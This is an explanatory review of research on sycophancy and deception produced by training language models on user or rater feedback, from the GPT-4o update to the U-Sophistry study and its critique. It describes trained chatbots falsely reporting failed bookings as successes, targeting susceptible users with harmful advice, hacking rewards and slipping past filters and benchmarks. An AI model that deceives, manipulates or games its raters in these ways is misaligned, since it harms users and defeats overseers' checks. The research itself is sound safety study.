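Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first account of the update, in which the company admitted that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Lines alleges that before he attempted suicide in March 2025, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. Those conversations took place weeks before the April update, so it can't have caused them. If the allegations are true, GPT-4o was dangerously agreeable before OpenAI added the new reward.

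The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations. The withdrawn update was in general use for only about four days, and nobody has shown how many of those cases, if any, it contributed to.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, calls sycophancy "a design feature". New York's attorney general asked about sycophancy in a subpoena served on OpenAI on 12 June, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Eight more states sued in October, arguing that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to build trust and then abused that trust, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young people and that no system was perfect.

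"Design feature" suggests more intent than the accounts of the April update support. Nobody has reported that OpenAI set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, and the company's own rules forbade flattery. But OpenAI chose the version that users returned to most, after its specialists had warned about the way that version talked. The investigations may reveal training details that OpenAI has not published.

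### Two readings of the episode

Critics can fairly call the April 2025 update a failure of feedback training in a product with 500 million weekly users. Users approved of flattery, training made the model more flattering, and their approval then helped persuade OpenAI to release it. A more reassuring reading is that OpenAI gave one signal too much weight, noticed the result and withdrew the update within days.

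If OpenAI's explanation is right, the reassuring reading better describes the training, because flattery was not an inevitable result of optimising a model against ratings. The earlier mix of rewards had kept sycophancy lower, and OpenAI later reduced it further with reinforcement learning on a different reward.

It is less convincing about how the company caught the mistake. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback and internal signals that weekend, but users complained publicly right away because the flattery was so crude. A model that endorsed slightly more of its users' bad decisions would have produced less striking screenshots, and might have stayed in use for months. The less extreme March version stayed in use until August.

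OpenAI has not said what the primary reward was, so it is unclear how strongly the case counts against RLHF in general. If the reward came mainly from paid annotators' preferences, then one form of human feedback had been restraining another, and the lesson is about untrained users rating replies to their own messages. If it came mainly from checks of accuracy or compliance with the Model Spec, then human approval had to be restrained by something other than human approval, which is much closer to what the critics claim.

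## Language models trained on simulated users who can be manipulated

The GPT-4o incident can't show what training on user feedback does by itself, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They trained small chatbots on the ratings of simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. The chatbots learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, one chatbot learned to give it to those users and to treat the rest normally.

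### The training loop

The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it talked with a new batch of simulated users, whose opening situations came from a pool of about 130,000 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. A second language model then rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. This rater was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in one setting where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini.

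The researchers converted the ratings into something like thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. From every 160 conversations, they used the ten with the highest ratings as positive examples for KTO and the ten with the lowest as negative ones. After training on these examples, the policy talked with the next batch of users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. KTO learns directly from labels, so the loop contained no reward model whose errors could explain the results.

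The researchers ran this loop in four settings. The table gives the average rating out of ten before and after training. In the therapy setting, the average covers only susceptible users.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the policy learned to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Approval of a harmful habit or plan | Encourage it | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Bookings | Not hearing about errors | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
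| Advice on risky actions | Having tried something harmful and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | Endorse even extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Training maximised these ratings as its reward, and GPT-4o-mini judged most of the harm separately. Before training, the policy almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

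In a therapy-style conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take a little heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained policy called it a great idea. When another user asked about political violence, the policy gave a speech praising Stalin. Both are examples of extreme sycophancy, because the users were already leaning towards the answers they received.

Advice on risky actions is closer to manipulation because the simulated users asking for it were undecided. One was a transplant patient wondering whether to skip a dose of anti-rejection medication. The trained policy replied that a single missed dose wouldn't make much difference. Simulated users who took the risky action reported a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so persuading them tended to earn the policy higher ratings.

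### A failed booking reported as a success

In one of the booking conversations, a user wanted a table for two at a restaurant called Skyline Vista. The policy called its booking tool, which returned an error because the reservation system was down. The error message included an instruction not to give false information. The user could not see the tool call or the error. The trained policy replied, "I've successfully booked a table for you and your partner."

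The tool failed in every conversation, and the rater's prompt stated that the user doesn't like errors, so honest replies tended to get low ratings. Since KTO can only reinforce replies that the policy produces, the lie probably developed gradually. Some early replies would have played down the error or changed the subject, and their higher ratings would have made them positive examples. The next round would have contained more evasive replies, and later rounds some that claimed success. A real user would discover the lie on arriving at the restaurant, but the simulated user rated the conversation before that point.

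The policy had instructions not to give booking details after an error. It had also been told that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the policy mentions it. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can override an explicit instruction, but it doesn't show that the policy inferred on its own what the user couldn't see.

The behavior also carried over between settings. A policy trained only on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings, where its average rating was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the untrained policy.

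### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot therapist wants approval for a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues mixed susceptible users, whom they call "gameable", with users who rated responsible advice highly. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes gave susceptible users traits such as depending heavily on the chatbot's guidance, and described the others as independent or open to change.

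In one example, the researchers gave two nearly identical cases to a policy trained with 2% susceptible users. In both, a restaurant owner named Mateo had shouted at his sous-chef, snapped at his wife and wanted to manage his anger. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the policy suggested exploring the causes of his stress. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

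Training favours this difference in treatment because of how an average works. Let $q$ be the share of susceptible users, $R_s$ their average rating and $R_o$ the average rating from everyone else. The overall average is

$$\bar R = q\,R_s + (1-q)\,R_o$$

If the policy can tell the two groups apart, it can change its replies to susceptible users without affecting $R_o$. Any such change that raises $R_s$ then raises the average, however small $q$ is. The next table uses the paper's ratings for therapy-style talk, and its last column applies the formula with $q = 0.02$.

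| Policy | Susceptible users | Other users | Average if 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained only with susceptible users | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

A policy that gave everyone harmful advice would do terribly with this population, but the policy trained on the mixture improved with both groups. Only 0.04 points of its gain of about 0.4 came from susceptible users, so a developer watching the average rating would have seen almost no sign of what was happening to them. Yet each highly rated conversation with a susceptible user could serve as a full training example, and conversations with other users did not contradict it because their notes looked different. The absolute number of such examples may therefore matter more than their share, and 2% of a product's 500 million users is ten million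 people.

However, the policy must recognise susceptible users. According to the first two rows of the table, harmful advice gains 4.3 points with a susceptible user and loses 5.4 with anyone else. It therefore raises expected reward only when the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds about 55%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a clue must be about 60 times as common among them as among others to reach that threshold. The notes in the main experiment were clear enough, but clues in real conversations might not be.

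Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious clues. Half the users in these experiments were susceptible, so even slight evidence would make one kind of user more likely than the other. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to target susceptible users even faster than with the original notes, so it did not need notes describing them as gullible. Other versions had no notes. The policy struggled to tell users apart from a single subtle message, but did better after seeing the user's response to its first reply. When it had this second exchange, or when both kinds of user opened with identical messages, 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users were harmful. The researchers expect these rates to depend on the share of susceptible users. They did not report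 an experiment that combined subtle clues with a share as low as 2%, which is probably the case closest to a real product.

### The policy's written reasoning

The researchers also had a policy write out its reasoning before each reply, after training it on simulated users of whom 10% were susceptible. With susceptible users, the reasoning nearly always included a justification of the harmful advice as good for them. In one test, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The policy still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies, sometimes on the grounds that the doctors were wrong. In rare cases, the reasoning explicitly mentioned exploiting a user's vulnerability.

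These passages are weak evidence that the policy intended to manipulate anyone. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, and the prompt pushed the policy to keep justifying its goals. Williams and colleagues call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. It makes it harder for developers to expose harmful behaviour by asking a model to explain itself.

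### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried to reduce the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used comparisons published by Anthropic and a similar dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, with safety data making up as much as 75% of the training examples. This had little effect, possibly because the safety examples did not resemble the situations in which harmful replies earned high ratings, so the policy could learn from both without conflict.

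The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto highly rated conversations in which the chatbot's replies were harmful. They tried giving it a generic instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

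In the booking tasks, the filter stopped the policy from learning to claim false successes, but the policy learned a subtler tactic. One user was considering a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the policy agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass, without mentioning the error. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one counted as deception, but it still let many such replies through.

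The filter failed for a different reason in therapy-style talk and political questions. It caught most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. For example, if mild approval of a gambling habit gets a higher rating than neutrality and both pass the filter, training pushes the policy towards approval and may continue past the filter's threshold. Using the same filter to block harmful replies after release should work much better in these two settings than filtering the training data did.

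In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares removing manipulation to playing whack-a-mole. As long as the ratings reward manipulation, removing one form leaves an incentive for another that is harder to detect. An audience member asked whether a model could identify susceptible users so that developers could exclude their ratings from training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit but had not tested it.

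### Sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks

Standard tests were poor at identifying the harmful policies. The researchers used two sycophancy tests from the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and others. One measures how much a user's suggestion changes the accuracy of quiz answers, and the other measures how much a user's stated opinion changes feedback on a piece of work. A third test measures how often a model produces toxic sentence completions. Lower scores are better on all three.

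| Training | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

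The tests did detect a problem with the policy trained only with susceptible therapy users, whose scores rose by about half on two of them. But the policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored slightly better than the original model, which is unsurprising because the test questions didn't include notes about a dependent user. The policy with added safety data scored better than the original model on all three tests and had the best score of any policy on two, but it still encouraged harmful habits. A developer who relied on these benchmarks might well have picked it as the safest.

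A better test would use conversations like those in training, including the users' histories. Usually only the developer has this data, so outsiders have difficulty checking a product for targeted harm.

### How realistic the simulated users were

The researchers wrote the raters' preferences into their prompts. In the overspending scenarios, for example, they wrote that a susceptible user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The therapy result therefore shows what training does when users reward harmful approval, but it is not evidence that real users reward it. The gap in ratings was also far larger than in live chats with real people, where Cheng, Lee and their co-authors found a gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

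Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general, but argue that it only has to be plausible for a small minority, because of the 2% result. Some people like having their views confirmed, or give a rating before the consequences of bad advice appear. Others can't see what the chatbot has done, or may deliberately reward bad behaviour. This is a good reply to the objection that most users are sensible. It is less convincing about how a chatbot would recognise the minority, because the clues in the main experiment were so reliable.

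The researchers also admit that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for a harmful action to always turn out well. But the booking result may not depend on constant failure. A policy can reliably detect a failed booking from the error message, so it could earn the highest ratings by booking honestly when the tool works and lying when it doesn't. If the tool failed only occasionally, the policy would have fewer chances to learn this strategy, but the strategy would still be rewarded.

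Simulated users can also behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. Simulated users became highly sycophantic in their first response and grew more so, whereas people's sycophancy rose only gently. This is a reason to doubt the details of the two settings that involved a second exchange. It matters less for therapy-style talk and political questions, where most conversations were a single message and reply. The difference could also become a practical problem, since *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes growing interest in using simulated users to train language models.

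The policies were small by the standards of 2026. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the effect wasn't limited to Llama. A frontier model would probably be better at inferring which users are susceptible, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the harm did not noticeably increase. They attribute this to unstable training.

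### Why annotators are harder to target

Paid annotators usually rate answers to prompts that someone else wrote, so the policy has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tactics that work on annotators on average, but it can't adapt to one annotator's weaknesses. If annotators' ratings were like those in therapy-style talk, harmful advice would get a higher average rating only if more than about 55% of annotators were susceptible. When the feedback comes from users and a reliable clue shows which of them are susceptible, the policy can learn to give those users harmful advice however few they are. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who converse with the model are an exception, because the conversation reveals something about them.

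This protection doesn't extend to weaknesses that everyone shares. Carroll points out that developers can't hide those from a model, because it will learn about them from the feedback. The booking lie would work on any annotator who saw only the chat, but one who could also read the tool's output would easily catch it. The experiment therefore suggests that showing raters more of what the model did would partly fix the problem, though it did not test this.

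The researchers did not test real users, which they say would have been costly and ethically difficult. They instead cite a 2024 study reporting that RLHF made a model better at misleading human evaluators. They argue that this result probably understates what would happen with users, because users are easier to exploit than evaluators. The argument is reasonable for flattery and bad personal advice, but weaker for factual claims that users eventually check, as the couple with the restaurant booking would.

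### Evidence from real users

Meta has trained a much larger model on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. About 0.1% of replies receive one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared two versions, each with a different weight on the Love reward, with a third trained without it, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

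Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The model's tone became more positive and "bubbly", while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Han and colleagues also report that an over-optimised model hacked the reward by repeatedly ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, so the reward model apparently learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals. As in the simulation, filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counter this bias.

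An affectionate goodbye is far less serious than encouraging drug use. The result may be milder partly because of the helpfulness and safety rewards, which Williams and colleagues' policies lacked, or because real users were less eager to reward harmful answers. However, the 28% is an average, and the arithmetic of the 2% experiment shows that harm to a small group can barely change an average.

There is more direct evidence that some real users approve of answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About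 one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the premise that some users reward harmful answers, although the study measured the potential for harm and usually couldn't observe what happened to the user afterwards. A high rating also doesn't prove that the chatbot manipulated anyone, since people may want to defer to it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for harm, so replacing users' ratings with such a model would not necessarily remove the incentive to give harmful answers.

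## Do models learn to mislead raters? A 2024 experiment and its re-examination

The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because researchers had written those preferences into their prompts. A separate question, which dates back to the start of RLHF, is whether training on ordinary judgements of quality makes a model better at misleading real people.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The method failed at first with the simulated hand described earlier, which only appeared to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth.

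### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of a policy's behaviour. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ the part the rater sees. The rater has beliefs $B$ about which events could have produced what they saw, and judges by the expected value:

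$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value in the rater's eyes. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is the one that looks best. Two errors separate looks from reality:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

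$E^+$ is how much the rater overestimates what happened, and $E^-$ is how much the rater underestimates it. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater and the rater overestimates it more on average. It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it less on average but its true value is lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

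Suppose a user asks an agent to install some software, and the installation fails half the time. Success is worth 3 to the user and not trying is worth 0. A failure is worth −1 if the error appears in the log, but −2 if the agent hides the error, because then the user doesn't find out. The rater sees only the log, which shows every success but is blank if the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure when the log is blank, they value a blank log at $0.2 \times (-2) = -0.4$.

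| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.4 |

RLHF would select the agent that hides errors. The rater overestimates it by 0.8 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. The incentive disappears if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, because a blank log then looks worse than a visible error. (The numbers are invented, but the example follows one of Lang and colleagues' own.)

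A suspicious rater can also do harm. Suppose a successful installation leaves the log blank unless the agent turns on long, detailed messages that the user would rather not read. A rater who thinks a blank log means the agent did nothing will push it towards printing those messages, a behavior called overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

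They proved that if a policy looks best to the rater but isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Its core is that the two errors account for the whole gap between looks and reality:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

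where the bars denote averages over the policy's behaviour. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The result also covers DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

The theorem describes the policy that perfect training would produce, so it doesn't predict whether real training would lead to the failure or how large the failure would be in practice. It also assumes that raters don't learn the policy's habits. In the installation example, a rater who learned that the agent always hides its failures would read a blank log as a failure and stop overestimating the agent's performance.

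Developers could in principle correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the training in four small test cases. The agent found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. But the method requires knowing what the rater believes, and developers usually don't know that.

### Testing human evaluators before and after training

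Lang and colleagues' raters fully understand whatever they see, but real raters may have all the information in front of them and lack the time to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, tested whether training teaches models to exploit this. Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, with special prompts, data or rewards. Wen and colleagues used what they described as a standard pipeline to see whether models become misleading without anyone intending it. They called this effect "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended".

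The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. APPS is a set of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

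The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reading task in two setups, using PPO with a different reward model in each. The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of about 8,500 arguments for answers to reading questions, taken from an earlier study of debate. The general reward model learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena.

The programming setup had no learned reward model, and no human judgements entered the training. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore gave a DeepSeek coding model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two tests that the starting model's programs passed most often, and 0 otherwise. This reward approximated a hurried rater's judgements well. Its correlation with evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator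 and another and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Both groups had passed a trial that removed careless workers. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading answer and could see the passage. They had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

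| Setup | Change in approval | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval is the share of answers that evaluators accepted as correct, and the error rate is the share of their judgements that were wrong. Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a two-option question is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

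The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setup. This small sample gives each rate a margin of error of roughly ten points, but the rises are probably too large to be due to chance. A few gullible evaluators can't explain them either, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming.

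The approval figures also hide something about correct answers. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, and suppose evaluators accept a share $T$ of the correct ones and $F$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{approval} = cT + (1-c)F, \qquad \text{error rate} = c(1-T) + (1-c)F$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves $c(2T-1)$. With the task-specific reward model, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6, so the difference fell by 9.6. If about half the answers were correct both before and after training, $T$ fell by about ten points. Evaluators were therefore rejecting more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones. The same calculation gives little change in $T$ for the other two setups, where the damage came almost entirely from wrong answers.

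### How the wrong answers persuaded people

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented or misused evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both versions wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. An evaluator noticed that the untrained model's quotation didn't rule out robots. The trained model strung together several quotations about coming from the stars, and an evaluator accepted them as sufficient evidence. The untrained model also sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

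The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on running it. In one case, evaluators accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

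The programming result is less surprising than the reading result. The model was rewarded for passing easy tests, and the evaluators also relied on easy tests, so it learned to pass almost exactly what they checked. Some wrong programs may also have become harder to catch because they were closer to being right, which would not require the model to have learned to mislead anyone. In another example from the paper, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the untrained model's passed none.

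A control experiment helps answer this objection. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding them for choosing the right option in the reading task and for passing every test in the programming task. They collected human judgements on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Evaluators of the programs became more confident and better calibrated, which would be unexpected if better programs were enough to fool them.

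The control is less informative for the reading task. Its reward depended only on the chosen option, so training didn't push the model to improve its arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The control therefore shows that PPO alone doesn't produce persuasive errors, but it doesn't show what would happen with a reward model that judged arguments well.

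The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. On programs from Wen and colleagues' trained model, the probe did little better than chance. That is unsurprising if the model did not internally register which programs were wrong, because a probe can more easily detect errors that the model recognises.

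### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the reading experiment to feedback from AI judges and ended up disputing it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they argue that faults in the pipeline probably produced much of the effect. Carroll had also worked on the study of simulated users, which had cited Wen and colleagues' result. The critics accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about ordinary RLHF with annotators.

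They first re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward model and reproduced its simulated part, in which the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each chose a single letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The pre-PPO model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that always picks the same letter gets about half of two-option questions right by chance, and accuracy in the original experiment was about 52% before training and 50% after.

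A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question, and it judged the text insufficient in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

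This is an extreme form of the problem Lang and colleagues analysed. A reward model without access to the story gives an accurate quotation and an invented one the same score if they sound equally plausible. The policy could rarely work out the right answer and would have received little reward for doing so, but it could still raise its score by arguing more persuasively.

The task-specific reward model was further handicapped because it had never seen passages in its own training either. The lead author told the critics that this design followed the earlier debate study, whose human judges couldn't read the whole story. But those judges could hear opposing arguments or question the model, and a tool marked which quotations came from the text.

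Chandna and colleagues also write that the paper doesn't mention these features of the setup, but an appendix table does show the missing passage. It lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as only the question, the options, the answer and the argument. A reader could easily have taken the table for shorthand, because it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the code gave the policy part of it. The table doesn't indicate that the passages were shortened.

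In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code that is harder for people to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading setup that used the general reward model. Llama 2 couldn't process the longer passages, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy had chosen first and argued for its choice afterwards. Finally, they instructed the reward model to distrust any quotation that an automatic check had not matched to the story.

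| Run | Policy model | Passage given to the policy | Passage given to the reward model | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, re-run | Llama 2 7B | Cut | None | Fell slightly |
| Full repair | Llama 3.1 8B | Full | Full | Rose from about 49% to 72% |
| New model and prompts only | Llama 3.1 8B | Cut | None | Stayed near chance |

With the full repair, the proxy reward and accuracy rose together. Optimising a reward model trained on ordinary Arena votes had made the policy much better at the task. The critics report that accuracy started at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and that many early responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish its answers. But accuracy reached 72%, well above chance, so the policy must also have learned to use the story.

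The last row of the table is an ablation, a run that restores some of the original conditions to see which change mattered. Accuracy no longer rose, which shows how much the full story had contributed. But accuracy didn't fall either, so the run didn't meet the critics' definition of reward hacking, which requires the proxy reward to rise while accuracy falls.

This result is hard to reconcile with Chandna and colleagues' own summary, which attributes the reward hacking to the cut passages and the reward model's missing context. The ablation kept both faults, yet the hacking, as they define it, disappeared. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop it, but the critics did not test these separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because a change of model or a slightly more realistic prompt removed it.

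The critics' definition is also narrower than the original claim. Wen and colleagues' main evidence was that people approved of more answers while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could fit that pattern if its arguments became more persuasive. Only a test with human evaluators could show whether this happened, and the critics did not recruit any. They repaired one of the three setups, partly because each run used eight high-end processors for about three days.

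### The original authors' reply

The December 2025 version of the critique includes a response from the original authors. They describe the work as a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for studying a failure, and say the flaws in the reward models were part of its design. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that an exploitable reward alone doesn't make a pipeline an intentional attempt to cause misbehaviour, but concede that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line in different places.

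They defend the missing passage as a realistic form of weak supervision, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long article. They defend the cuts because popular reinforcement learning software often truncates text, and many companies outside the leading laboratories can't afford to train on long passages.

The reply is right about intention, since nobody told the model to fabricate evidence and the study set out to examine a flawed reward. It is less convincing about realism. Limited time makes a rater unreliable, but a reward model without the passage cannot check answers against it at all. The study's evaluators, who had three minutes and the passage, rejected more than half of the untrained model's wrong answers. A reward model that imitated them with the same information would have penalised at least some falsehoods.

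Giving the policy a shortened passage is even harder to defend as weak supervision, because it limited what the model knew rather than what the rater could check. A developer might do this by mistake or to save money, but would probably notice that the model answered B to nearly every question. The paper also presented its pipeline as standard and contrasted it with studies that built in the flaw, so readers had little reason to see the experiment as a model organism.

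### What remains of each result

The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation or find a fault in it. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The result still matters because the models had been optimised against a reward model and had never interacted with these evaluators. Training them to sound plausible to the reward model, which had less information than the evaluators, also made them more persuasive to the evaluators.

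Standard RLHF largely fails to explain the result in the reading setup with the general reward model, because a more realistic version of the training made the model more accurate. More than a quarter of the repaired model's answers are still wrong, and these may be more persuasive than before. The false positive rate is calculated only from wrong answers, so it could rise even while accuracy improves, and nobody has measured it for the repaired model.

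Nobody has fixed the setup with the task-specific reward model. That reward model was not given the passage during its training or during PPO, so there is no reason to trust this setup more than the other reading setup. Its error rate after training, 58.5%, was the worst, but that figure shouldn't be cited as a measurement of what ordinary RLHF does.

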